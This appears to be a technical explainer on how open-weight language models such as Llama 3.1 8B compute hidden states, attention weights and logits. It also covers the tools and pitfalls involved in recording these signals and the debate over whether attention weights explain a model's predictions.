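# Hidden states, attention weights and logits of open-weight language models as evidence about model decisions

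## How a language model produces hidden states, attention weights and logits

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, even if its training data is unpublished. Researchers who run such a model on their own machines can inspect every number it computes between the prompt and the next word. Most attempts to explain an output start from three kinds of these numbers. Hidden states are the vectors that the model holds for each piece of text after each stage of processing. Attention weights are shares, between 0 and 1, that determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text when it processes a later one. Logits are the raw scores that the model gives to every possible next piece of text.

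Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about a model's decisions from its hidden states, attention weights and logits. The smallest decision a model makes is to output one token (a word or a fragment of a word) rather than any other. Refusing a request or answering "yes" to a question takes one or more of these decisions. The disagreement is easier to follow with some knowledge of how the model computes these numbers.

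Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, is a convenient example because its design is conventional, though it is small and old by the standards of 2026. According to the model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta released the model on 23 July 2024 and requires users to accept a licence before downloading it. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes a standard transformer and credits the improvement over earlier versions mainly to better data and larger scale. A transformer is a neural network built from repeated layers that let each position in a text use information from other positions. Llama is a decoder-only transformer, which means each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

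### From text to vectors

Northeastern University's course page *Week 1* uses the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the model in its example continues with "trumpet". We use the same prompt for Llama. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its index in a fixed vocabulary. We assume it produces four tokens here, one per word, and leave out the start-of-text marker that Llama tokenizers usually add at the front. Meta's paper rounds the vocabulary size to 128,000. A parameter file on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives the exact figure as 128,256, and its settings match the 8B model.

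Each index selects one row of the embedding matrix, which has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns. That row is the token's starting vector, written $x_i^0$ for position $i$. The starting vector for "the" is the same in every sentence, because only the layers above add information from the context.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward network, and each of these blocks works on a normalised copy of the current vector. The normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its $d = 4{,}096$ entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant:

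$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, $\gamma$ holds the learned constants, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

### How an attention head computes its weights

An attention block contains 32 parallel heads. Each head computes queries, keys and values from the normalised vectors. In this model, each query, key and value is a vector of 128 numbers. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, gives the usual intuition that a query represents the information a position needs, a key represents the information a position can supply, and a value represents the content that passes between them. The head computes $q_i = \tilde{x}_i W_Q$, $k_j = \tilde{x}_j W_K$ and $v_j = \tilde{x}_j W_V$, where the three matrices are learned. Llama also rotates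 each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the comparison between queries and keys takes word order into account.

The head then scores each permitted position by the dot product of query and key, divides by the square root of the head's width $d_h = 128$, and applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)} \qquad \text{for } j \le i$$

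The attention weight is zero for later positions, $j > i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents the model from looking up the next token it must predict during training.

For example, suppose one head, at the position of "the", computes scaled scores of 1, 3, 2 and 0 for "Miles", "Davis", "plays" and "the". The exponentials are about 2.7, 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 31.2, so the attention weights are 0.09, 0.64, 0.24 and 0.03. Without the division by $\sqrt{128}$ (about 11.3), the softmax would have put more than 99.99 per cent of the weight on "Davis". The division is there to stop dot products from growing with the width of the head, because a softmax that puts almost all the weight on one token leaves very little gradient for training.

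Repeating the calculation for every position gives a square table called the head's attention pattern. Each row sums to 1, and every entry above the diagonal is zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row's only nonzero weight is always 1 and carries no information about the text.

The weights determine a mixture of value vectors, which an output matrix $W_O$ converts back to the full width of 4,096:

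$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that this operation has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine which positions a head gathers information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes and in what form it passes it on. A weight of 0.64 on "Davis" therefore gives the share of one vector in a mixture, but doesn't show what that vector contains. Above the first layer, the vector at "Davis" may already contain information that a head in an earlier layer copied from "Miles".

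Llama saves memory by computing only eight sets of keys and values per layer, with four heads sharing each set. Each head still has its own queries, so a run produces 32 separate attention patterns per layer and 1,024 in the whole model.

### The residual stream

The outputs of the heads do not replace the vector at a position. The model adds them to it, and then adds the output of the feed-forward network as well. In a form that follows Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with the normalisation written out, layer $l$ computes

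$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{32} o_i^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}^l\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\text{mid}}\big)$$

The vector $x_i^l$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. In Llama, each layer applies attention before the feed-forward network, so the feed-forward network's input already includes the attention result. The Northeastern page simplifies this by giving both blocks the same earlier state as input.

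The feed-forward network expands its input to 14,336 numbers and compresses the result to 4,096 again. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the version that Llama-style models use. In the row-vector notation used here it reads

$$\mathrm{FFN}(\tilde{x}) = \big[\mathrm{SiLU}(\tilde{x} W_{\text{gate}}) \odot \tilde{x} W_{\text{up}}\big] W_{\text{down}}$$

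where SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers nearly unchanged and flattens large negative ones towards zero. The network treats each position in isolation. If the vector at "the" comes to contain anything about Miles Davis, an attention head must have carried it there.

Elhage and colleagues popularised the name residual stream for the resulting running sum. They think of it as a communication channel that performs no computation itself, but that every block reads from and writes to. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, in a standard transformer of this design, the stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions. Much of the interest in hidden states arises because any information about the prompt that a late layer uses, beyond what its own parameters hold, must have passed through them.

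The last hidden state at a position is a sum of vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B it has 1,057 terms: the embedding, 1,024 head outputs and 32 feed-forward outputs. Information that one component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. They also point out that, leaving normalisation aside, rotating the whole vector space and adjusting every matrix that interacts with it would produce a model with the same behaviour. There is therefore no strong reason to expect any one of the 4,096 entries to mean something by itself. A property of the text is more likely to correspond to a direction that involves many entries.

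### From the last hidden state to the next token

After layer 32 the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z_i = \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(x_i^{32}\big)\, W_U, \qquad p_i(t) = \frac{\exp(z_{i,t})}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_{i,u})}$$

The entries of $z_i$ are the logits, and the softmax on the right turns them into probabilities. The logit for "trumpet" is the dot product of the normalised state with the "trumpet" column.

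Ferrando and colleagues leave the final normalisation out of their formula for the logits, while *VISIT* (2023) includes it when describing the same step for GPT-2-like models. Omitting it simplifies the analysis, because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so each of the 1,057 terms would make its own contribution to the logit of "trumpet". Normalisation divides all the terms by a number that depends on their total, so the logit can be split into separate contributions only if that number is treated as fixed.

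Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If "trumpet" has a logit of 18 and "piano" has a logit of 16, "trumpet" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as "piano". Adding 5 to every logit would not change the probabilities.

The embedding matrix takes in the current token and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ scores candidates for the next, so $W_U$ does not undo the embedding, despite its name. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which can only embed a token and unembed it again. At best, such a model approximates how often each token follows the current one, so "Barack" raises the score of "Obama". The two matrices can be entirely separate sets of parameters, as in the Hugging Face configuration of a model derived from Llama 3 8B.

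The model computes a row of logits at each of the four positions, scoring candidates for the token that follows. The software uses only the row at "the", the last position, to continue the prompt. It takes the highest-scoring token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The causal mask prevents the new token from changing the hidden states at earlier positions, so the software can keep their keys and values in memory and reuse them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, for another Llama-based model, that a prompt's last position is the only one with access to the entire input, so it is the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the whole prompt.

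### The size of each signal and the question it seems to answer

Hugging Face's *Llama 2*, which documents the code that also runs Llama 3.1, specifies the form of the hidden states, attention weights and logits. For a single prompt of $n$ tokens, Llama 3.1 8B produces the following:

| Signal | Shape | Count for $n = 4$ | Question it seems to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 33 arrays of $n \times 4{,}096$ | 540,672 | What does the model represent at this position and depth? |
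| Attention weights | 32 arrays of $32 \times n \times n$ | 16,384 | From which positions did this head gather information? |
| Logits | one array of $n \times 128{,}256$ | 513,024 | Which token is the model about to output? |

There are 33 hidden states because the embedding output counts as one. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same convention for this model. For a short prompt, attention weights take the least storage of the three signals, but their size grows with the square of the prompt's length.

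Other open models differ from this pattern in architecture as well as size. According to *LIMINAL* (2025), DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, computes keys and values from a compressed shared representation, and in most layers replaces the single feed-forward network with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks of which only some run for a given token. Such models also produce hidden states, attention weights and logits, but a method tuned on Llama may not work on them without changes.

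### Reading a signal and explaining a decision

The questions in the table are about meaning, but the arrays have no labels. Interpreting them takes a readout, which is any rule that turns an internal signal into something a person can interpret. Suppose a customer has photographed a bakery's kitchen every minute and wants to know why the baker took her loaves out of the oven when she did. The photographs are the recorded signal, and reading the time off the wall clock in them is a readout. Because a readout can recover the time, the time is decodable from the photographs, even if the baker never looked at the clock.

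An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who hear it, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the outcome. Suppose a baker takes her loaves out at twenty past six every morning. "She goes by the clock" is plausible, but it is not faithful if she actually goes by the colour of the crust. If the crust always reaches the right colour at that time, more photographs of her at work will not show which she uses. Setting the clock ten minutes fast might, and that would be an intervention. In a language model, an intervention means changing an internal signal during a run and measuring the change in the output. Someone may be able to decode from the hidden state at "the" that the sentence is about a jazz musician, but this does not show that the information raised the logit of "trumpet".

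*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. It defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case there, because the judge would trust an explanation that misrepresents how the model reached its prediction.

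Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better user performance with an explanation does not show that it is faithful either. Their hypothetical example is a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and their results would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

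The forward pass, with every multiplication included, is a perfectly faithful explanation of any output, but it is useless to a human reader. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) hold in *Is Attention Explanation?* that an explanation must be somewhat transparent to its user. Any explanation short enough to understand leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful without exception, because every method will eventually fail that test. Their proposal is sensible, but they left how to measure degrees of faithfulness as an open problem.

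Researchers disagree about which signals can support a faithful explanation, and how. Some take attention weights to show which parts of the input a prediction relied on, a claim whose history of dispute since 2019 is traced by Bibal and colleagues. Others use hidden states, either converting them into scores over the model's vocabulary with a readout called a lens or training separate decoders to recover what they represent. Others treat the output logits as evidence, since they record how the model ranked every alternative to the token it produced. Researchers with the strictest standard hold that observing any of these signals only suggests hypotheses, and that an explanation must rest on interventions such as activation patching, which replaces a signal in one run with its value from another.

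## What open weights let a researcher record

The data a researcher can record depends on who runs the model. A commercial chat service may return only text. By sending it the same prompt many times, a researcher can estimate how often the model gives each answer, but is likely to miss rare ones. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples.

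### Access levels

Some providers also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, a user can request them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but sometimes receives fewer. If the token the model produced is not among the top 20, the API returns −9999.0 instead of its log-probability.

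A log-probability is a logit minus an amount that is the same for every token at that position:

$$\log p_i(t) = z_{i,t} - \log \sum_u \exp(z_{i,u})$$

The gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between the two logits, so the top 20 log-probabilities are enough to compare "yes" with "no" if both are among them. With a vocabulary the size of Llama's, the other 128,236 scores would be missing. The interface also lets users add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token before sampling. This is a limited intervention, since it acts on the last step of the computation and gives no access to the earlier steps.

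Even this access is unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported getting up to five log-probabilities per position from GPT-5.1, but a server error when requesting two or more from GPT-5.2. Another user quoted an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. These are users' reports, not official policy, and at least one of the failing models later worked again.

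A researcher who lacks the hardware to run an open-weight model can record its internal signals through a shared service. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes a Python library, NNsight, and a computing service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps open-weight models loaded for many users at once. The researcher writes an experiment as ordinary code, which NNsight converts into a graph of operations. NDIF runs those operations inside the model's forward pass and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving, so an activation-patching experiment can return a single difference between logits instead of gigabytes of hidden states. Researchers can also obtain gradients this way.

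Researchers work remotely mainly because the models are large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a figure of 1 terabyte of GPU memory for running a 530-billion-parameter model. NDIF's *NNsight* offers free access to hosted models, including several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B. Users can study only models that the service hosts and whose providers have authorised them, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

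Such services matter because much interpretability research has studied weaker models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those since February 2023 studied models that score below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The survey is more than two years old, but many of the field's standard results date from that period and may not carry over to stronger models.

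With full local weights, a researcher can record any intermediate number, change it during a run, edit the parameters or train the model further. She can also compute gradients such as $\partial z_{\text{trumpet}} / \partial x_i^l$, which gives the rate at which the logit of "trumpet" would change if she moved the hidden state $x_i^l$ slightly in any direction. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes only, so she has to make a large change to learn its effect.

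| Access | What the researcher can record | What she can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sampled tokens | The prompt | Rare outputs stay invisible |
| Top-20 log-probabilities | Up to 20 scores per position | The prompt and a bias on chosen tokens | No internal signals |
| NNsight with NDIF | Signals and gradients from hosted models | Internal signals, and a copy of the parameters | Choice of models |
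| Local weights | Everything the model computes | Everything, including further training | Her own hardware |

### Recording software

Output flags are the simplest way to record the three signals locally. Hugging Face's Transformers library returns logits by default, and the settings `output_hidden_states=True` and `output_attentions=True` add hidden states and attention weights. To record anything the library doesn't expose through flags, such as the output of one feed-forward network, a researcher can attach a forward hook. This is a function that PyTorch, the framework underneath most open models, calls after a chosen component has run. The hook receives the component's output and can save it for analysis or replace it to intervene in the computation.

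Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use an example to show how little code an intervention takes. They give Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three of the 14,336 numbers inside one feed-forward network to 10 at the last position. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment takes six lines of code with PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight.

Ordinary hooks give access only to a component's inputs and outputs, so they miss numbers that the component computes and discards internally. TransformerLens, a library for research on language models, exposes these numbers by running its own version of the model with named access points at the intermediate steps, which requires converting the weights first. In tests by NNsight's own developers, loading Llama 3.1 8B took 20.6 seconds with TransformerLens and between 4.5 and 6 seconds with NNsight and two similar libraries.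 Activation patching on 32 examples took about a third of a second with all four, so speed is a poor reason to choose between them on a single machine.

Recording hidden states is harder when generating text at scale. vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models to many users, gets part of its speed from replaying fixed sequences of GPU operations, called CUDA graphs, which ordinary hooks interrupt. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, by Schmitt-Ulms, describes a built-in alternative added in version 0.18.0. vLLM already supported speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the large model to check, and some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input. The new feature sets up a dummy draft model that only stores the hidden states it receives, and a second component writes them to disk. The user can choose which layers to save, but the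 feature saves hidden states only for prompt tokens. To get them for generated text, a researcher can send the prompt and the answer back together as a new prompt. Because of the causal mask, this second pass computes the same states, apart from rounding.

vLLM Hook, a plug-in from IBM, covers more. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe three functions: capturing hidden states, capturing queries and keys, and steering the model by modifying hidden states during generation. The new version keeps CUDA graphs by default, and its developers describe the slowdown as small without giving a figure. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, which documents an earlier version, claims that its hidden states are numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's native feature. Another plug-in, vLLM-Lens, records and steers the residual stream only, but it can spread a model over several machines and so reaches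 open models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Among the tools for vLLM, DMI (Deep Model Inspector), from the University of Maryland, records the widest range of internal data. It inserts recording points into the model that copy data into a reserved GPU buffer. A separate process then moves the data to main memory while the model keeps computing. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, written by DMI's developers, compares DMI with vLLM's native hidden-state capture on Qwen3-4B. The native feature captured 37 hidden-state tensors per request. DMI's recording points fired about 438 times per forward pass and captured queries, keys, values, feed-forward inputs and outputs, and logits in addition to hidden states, producing about 13 times as much data per token.

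The speed figures for DMI also come from its developers. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured the overhead of several methods on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For recording hidden states and logits, the average overhead was 1.9 per cent with DMI, 29.1 per cent with the fastest alternative (a hand-written generation loop around Hugging Face's output flags) and 39.1 per cent with NNsight. With seven recording points per layer, the averages were 3.6 per cent for DMI, 46.9 per cent for PyTorch hooks and 62.3 per cent for NNsight. They also found that vLLM Hook was 10 to 15 times slower than plain vLLM at producing the first token, but they tested a version that predates the CUDA-graph support.

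For a few hundred short prompts, the output flags are enough. DMI is also less mature than its benchmarks suggest. ProjectDMX's *DMI* describes it as a research preview that supports only the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families.

### Why fast attention leaves no attention weights behind

None of these tools can copy attention weights from a model running at full speed, because modern software never stores them. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that the basic implementation writes the full attention matrix to memory, which becomes a bottleneck. Fused implementations such as FlashAttention combine several steps into one operation and work in blocks small enough for the GPU's fast on-chip memory.

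For each query, a fused kernel (a single GPU program) keeps only three things: the largest score so far, $m$, a running sum of exponentials, $\ell$, and a running mixture of value vectors, $o$. For each new block of scores $s_j$ it updates them:

$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j), \quad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \quad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

After the last block it divides $o$ by $\ell$, which gives the same mixture as the ordinary softmax.

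In the earlier example, the scores for "Miles", "Davis", "plays" and "the" are 1, 3, 2 and 0. When the kernel processes them in blocks of two, the first block gives $m = 3$ and $\ell = e^{-2} + 1 \approx 1.14$, so "Davis" would have a share of 0.88 if the text ended there. The second block raises $\ell$ to about 1.55, and the share falls to its true value of 0.64. The denominator $\ell$ is complete only after the last block, and by then the kernel has discarded the earlier scores. It therefore never stores a table of the attention weights, even though they affect the output.

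To recover the attention weights, a researcher switches to the basic implementation, called "eager" in Hugging Face. She can select it when loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`, or later with `set_attn_implementation`, without reloading. She can do this efficiently by generating the text with a fused kernel, saving the exact tokens, then switching to eager and passing the whole sequence through the model once with `output_attentions=True`. Yu and colleagues used eager attention this way to capture every attention pattern of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 448 heads, in one forward pass.

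vLLM Hook takes a different route. It saves queries and keys and recomputes the weights of chosen heads afterwards. An example configuration in Ko and colleagues lists 41 heads of a Granite model and saves the query of the last token only, which is enough for their purpose of detecting malicious instructions in a prompt.

Researchers can also write their own attention function, for instance to log scores as the model computes them. Hugging Face warns that if someone registers such a function without registering a mask function under the same name, the library skips mask creation and passes no mask to the attention layers. Each position can then draw on later tokens unless the custom function enforces the causal mask itself. The program still runs without an error, but the attention patterns, hidden states and logits it produces come from a computation the model was never trained for.

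Users who supply their own masks can make a similar mistake. The model adds a numerical mask to the scores before the softmax, so 0 keeps a position and minus infinity removes it. A mask that uses 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove" excludes no positions.

Two checks can catch errors in recorded attention weights and hidden states. In a causal model, every attention weight above the diagonal must be zero, so the first token must give all its weight to itself. Changing the last token of a prompt must also leave the hidden states at all earlier positions unchanged, apart from rounding.

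### How much storage the signals need

At 2 bytes per number, a run of Llama 3.1 8B on $n$ tokens produces:

- hidden states: $33 \times 4{,}096 \times n \times 2$ bytes
- attention weights: $32 \times 32 \times n^2 \times 2$ bytes
- logits: $128{,}256 \times n \times 2$ bytes

| Signal | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.27 GB | 2.7 GB |
| Attention weights | 2.0 GB | 205 GB |
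| Logits | 0.26 GB | 2.6 GB |

Attention weights take up more space than hidden states once the text exceeds 132 tokens, about a paragraph. At 10,000 tokens, they need more than ten times the space of the model's parameters, which take up about 16 GB at the same precision. Nearly half of the stored attention weights are zeros above the diagonal, but leaving them out still leaves about 102 GB.

Most questions can be answered with far less data. The row of attention weights at the last position, for all 1,024 heads, takes about 20 MB at 10,000 tokens. Saving every query and key instead of the attention weights takes about 3.3 GB, because each token has 32 queries and 8 keys per layer, each with 128 numbers. Any attention pattern can be recomputed from these. The main way to save space on hidden states is to record only some layers. Schmitt-Ulms reports 268 MB for four layers of Qwen3-8B over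 about 8,000 tokens.

Moving the data can be harder than storing it. In a test that processed prompts without generating text, Yu and colleagues measured an overhead of 13 to 32 per cent for DMI with a small set of recording points. With all 325 points enabled, including attention patterns, the overhead was 575 to 726 per cent. The GPU produced data faster than its connection to main memory could carry it, so a larger buffer only delayed the slowdown.

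### How architecture changes what there is to record

The sums above assume that every layer has a full attention pattern for every head. Many recent open models break that assumption.

Llama 3.1 uses grouped-query attention, in which each head still has its own attention pattern but four heads share each set of keys. A researcher who recomputes attention weights from saved data must therefore match each head to the right keys, and changing one key alters four patterns. Fast implementations of DeepSeek V3's latent attention work directly with a compressed representation and never produce separate keys, so a hook on the keys may have nothing to record.

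Sliding-window attention restricts a layer to the most recent tokens. In Google's Gemma 3 (2025), five of every six layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025), every second layer attends only to the last 128. Attention weights outside the window are zero whether or not the tokens are relevant, because the layer cannot attend to them. The gpt-oss models also add a learned term to the softmax denominator, which lets a head give little weight to every token. Their attention weights can therefore sum to less than 1, and rescaling each row to 1 removes the record of how much total weight the head gave to the tokens.

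Linear attention has no softmax pattern at all. In its simplest form, a layer keeps a matrix $S$ that summarises everything so far, adds each new token to it and reads from it with a query:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + k_i^\top v_i, \qquad o_i = q_i S_i = \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

The products $q_i \cdot k_j$ look like attention weights, but they can be negative and don't sum to 1. Practical versions also decay or overwrite old information, so a token's contribution depends on what came after it. Three of every four layers in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) are of this kind, and Qwen3.5 (2026) keeps the hybrid design. In such a model, a researcher can record attention weights for only a quarter of the layers, but can still record all the hidden states and logits.

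In mixture-of-experts models, a researcher can also record routing scores. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to the few that score highest. The smaller gpt-oss model chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, which gives 768 routing scores per token. These scores show which parameters the model used for that token. Llama has no routing scores because every token passes through all of its parameters.

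### Indexing and precision

A numbering error can lead a researcher to attribute a correct value to the wrong layer. Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the embedding at index 0, so `hidden_states[17]` is the output of the seventeenth layer. PyTorch numbers the layers from 0, so that same layer is `layers[16]`. A researcher who finds a property in `hidden_states[17]` and then intervenes on `layers[17]` changes the layer after the one that produced it.

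For Llama, Hugging Face returns the final hidden state after the last normalisation, so the last entry in the list is $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_i^{32})$ rather than $x_i^{32}$. Someone who normalises it again before applying the unembedding matrix $W_U$ multiplies by the learned constants $\gamma$ twice and gets wrong logits. Other models and tools may differ, but a researcher can check by multiplying the last entry by $W_U$ and comparing the result with the model's own logits. If they match, the state is already normalised. A hook on the last layer gives the state before normalisation.

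During generation, the first step returns hidden states for the whole prompt, and each later step returns them for one new token. The last generated token has no hidden state, because the model stops before processing it. Hugging Face's `generate` function can return both `logits`, which are the raw values, and `scores`, which include adjustments such as temperature.

Numerical precision limits how finely a researcher can read these signals. Many models compute in bf16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Logits of 18.00 and 18.05 both round to 18, and two tokens with the same stored logit could have differed in probability by up to about 13 per cent before rounding.

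Recording these numbers can change them. Yu and colleagues found that most of their recording points left the output of Qwen3-0.6B identical to the last bit, but recording queries and keys in bf16 changed it. Without the recording point, the software merges neighbouring operations and keeps the intermediate result at 32 bits. The recording point forces it to write a rounded 16-bit copy to memory. The difference disappeared at full 32-bit precision. Switching between software packages causes similar mismatches. Schmitt-Ulms names small discrepancies between Transformers and vLLM as a source of bugs for people who extract hidden states with one and use them with the other.

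Quantisation has larger effects. It stores each weight as a small integer times a shared scale, often with 4 bits instead of 16, so that Llama 3.1 8B fits in roughly 5 GB. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. Rounding errors like this in billions of weights alter every later hidden state, attention weight and logit. Most outputs may stay the same, but where two tokens are nearly tied, the quantised model can choose a different one from the original, and all the text after it then differs. Signals from a quantised model are evidence about that version of the model. To compare it with the original, a researcher should feed both the same saved tokens instead of letting each generate its own.

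### What the weights leave out

The most important omission from an open-weight release is usually the training data. Meta describes how it built Llama 3.1's training set but has not released the data. A researcher can trace how information at "Davis" reaches the last position and raises the logit of "trumpet", but she can't look up how often Miles Davis and trumpets occurred together in training. She also can't be sure whether a correct answer to a test question reflects a general ability or a memorised copy of the question. An explanation of why the model output a token can concern the computation or the training that shaped it, and the weights let her directly examine only the computation.

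Final weights also omit the intermediate versions of the model, so a researcher can't tell from them when the model acquired an ability or which abilities it acquired first. A few projects, including EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo, also release their training data and checkpoints saved during training. This makes their models useful for such questions even though stronger open models exist.

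When a company offers an open-weight model as a service, the weights don't include the hidden instructions, sampling settings, filters or quantisation the company applies. A researcher who runs the model locally with a different setup may not reproduce the output they want to explain.

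## The view that attention weights show what a prediction relied on

Attention weights seem to need less interpretation than hidden states or logits because each weight is a share of a total and belongs to a token, and software can display the weights as a heatmap over the prompt. If a head at the token "the" gives "Davis" a weight of 0.64, a reader might conclude that the model relied on "Davis" to predict "trumpet".

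The transformer architecture partly supports this view. An attention head gets information from earlier positions only through its attention weights, so a position with a weight of zero contributes nothing through that head. The weights are also part of the computation that produces the output, whereas a model's written account of its reasoning may have little to do with that computation.

### Heads with stable roles

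Some heads behave so regularly that researchers can predict their attention patterns on new text. The best-known are induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose a prompt reads "Miles Davis plays the trumpet. Miles". In an early layer, a head copies information about each token into the hidden state at the next position, so the hidden state at "Davis" records that "Miles" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Miles" matches that record, so the head attends to "Davis" and raises the logit for "Davis" as the next token.

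Researchers can test this account on meaningless text. If they give the model 50 random tokens and then repeat them, position 60 holds the same token as position 10, so an induction head at position 60 should attend to position 11. Its attention pattern should show a diagonal stripe across the second copy. Because the tokens are random, familiar phrases can't explain the result.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, looked for such regularities without deciding in advance what they should be. They treated attention patterns as images, hid half of each image and trained a vision model to reconstruct it, using 72 million patterns from three sizes of StarCoder2, an open-weight family of models for code. They then grouped by similarity the patterns each head produced while StarCoder2 completed Java programs. Some groups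 resembled the patterns of induction heads. Others contained square structures that the researchers had not found in earlier work, and that did not appear when they fed the model random tokens.

The groups also gave some information about whether StarCoder2's next token was correct. A classifier given only the group of each head's pattern was right 55 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Half of the sampled completions were correct, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, and on several tasks the gain was small. Switching off a few of the heads most informative to the classifier improved the model's accuracy, but switching off hundreds destroyed it. Katzy and colleagues say their method finds patterns that deserve closer study but does not explain them.

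This kind of evidence supports claims about what an attention head does across many inputs. People usually use a heatmap to make a stronger claim, that one prediction relied on particular words because those words had large weights.

### Tests on recurrent models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that stronger claim. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

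Most of their models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer mixes these vectors, and a final layer turns the mixture into a prediction. For comparison, they tested a convolutional model and a simpler one that computes each word's vector without using the neighbouring words. The tasks were classifying film reviews, news, tweets and hospital records, answering questions about a text, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

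They compared attention weights with two measures of each word's importance. The first was the gradient of the output with respect to the word, calculated with the attention weights held fixed. The second, called leave-one-out, was how much the prediction changed when that word alone was removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for no relationship. Some of their averages follow.

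| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, simple model | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Baseball posts, against hockey | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Acute anaemia, against chronic | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

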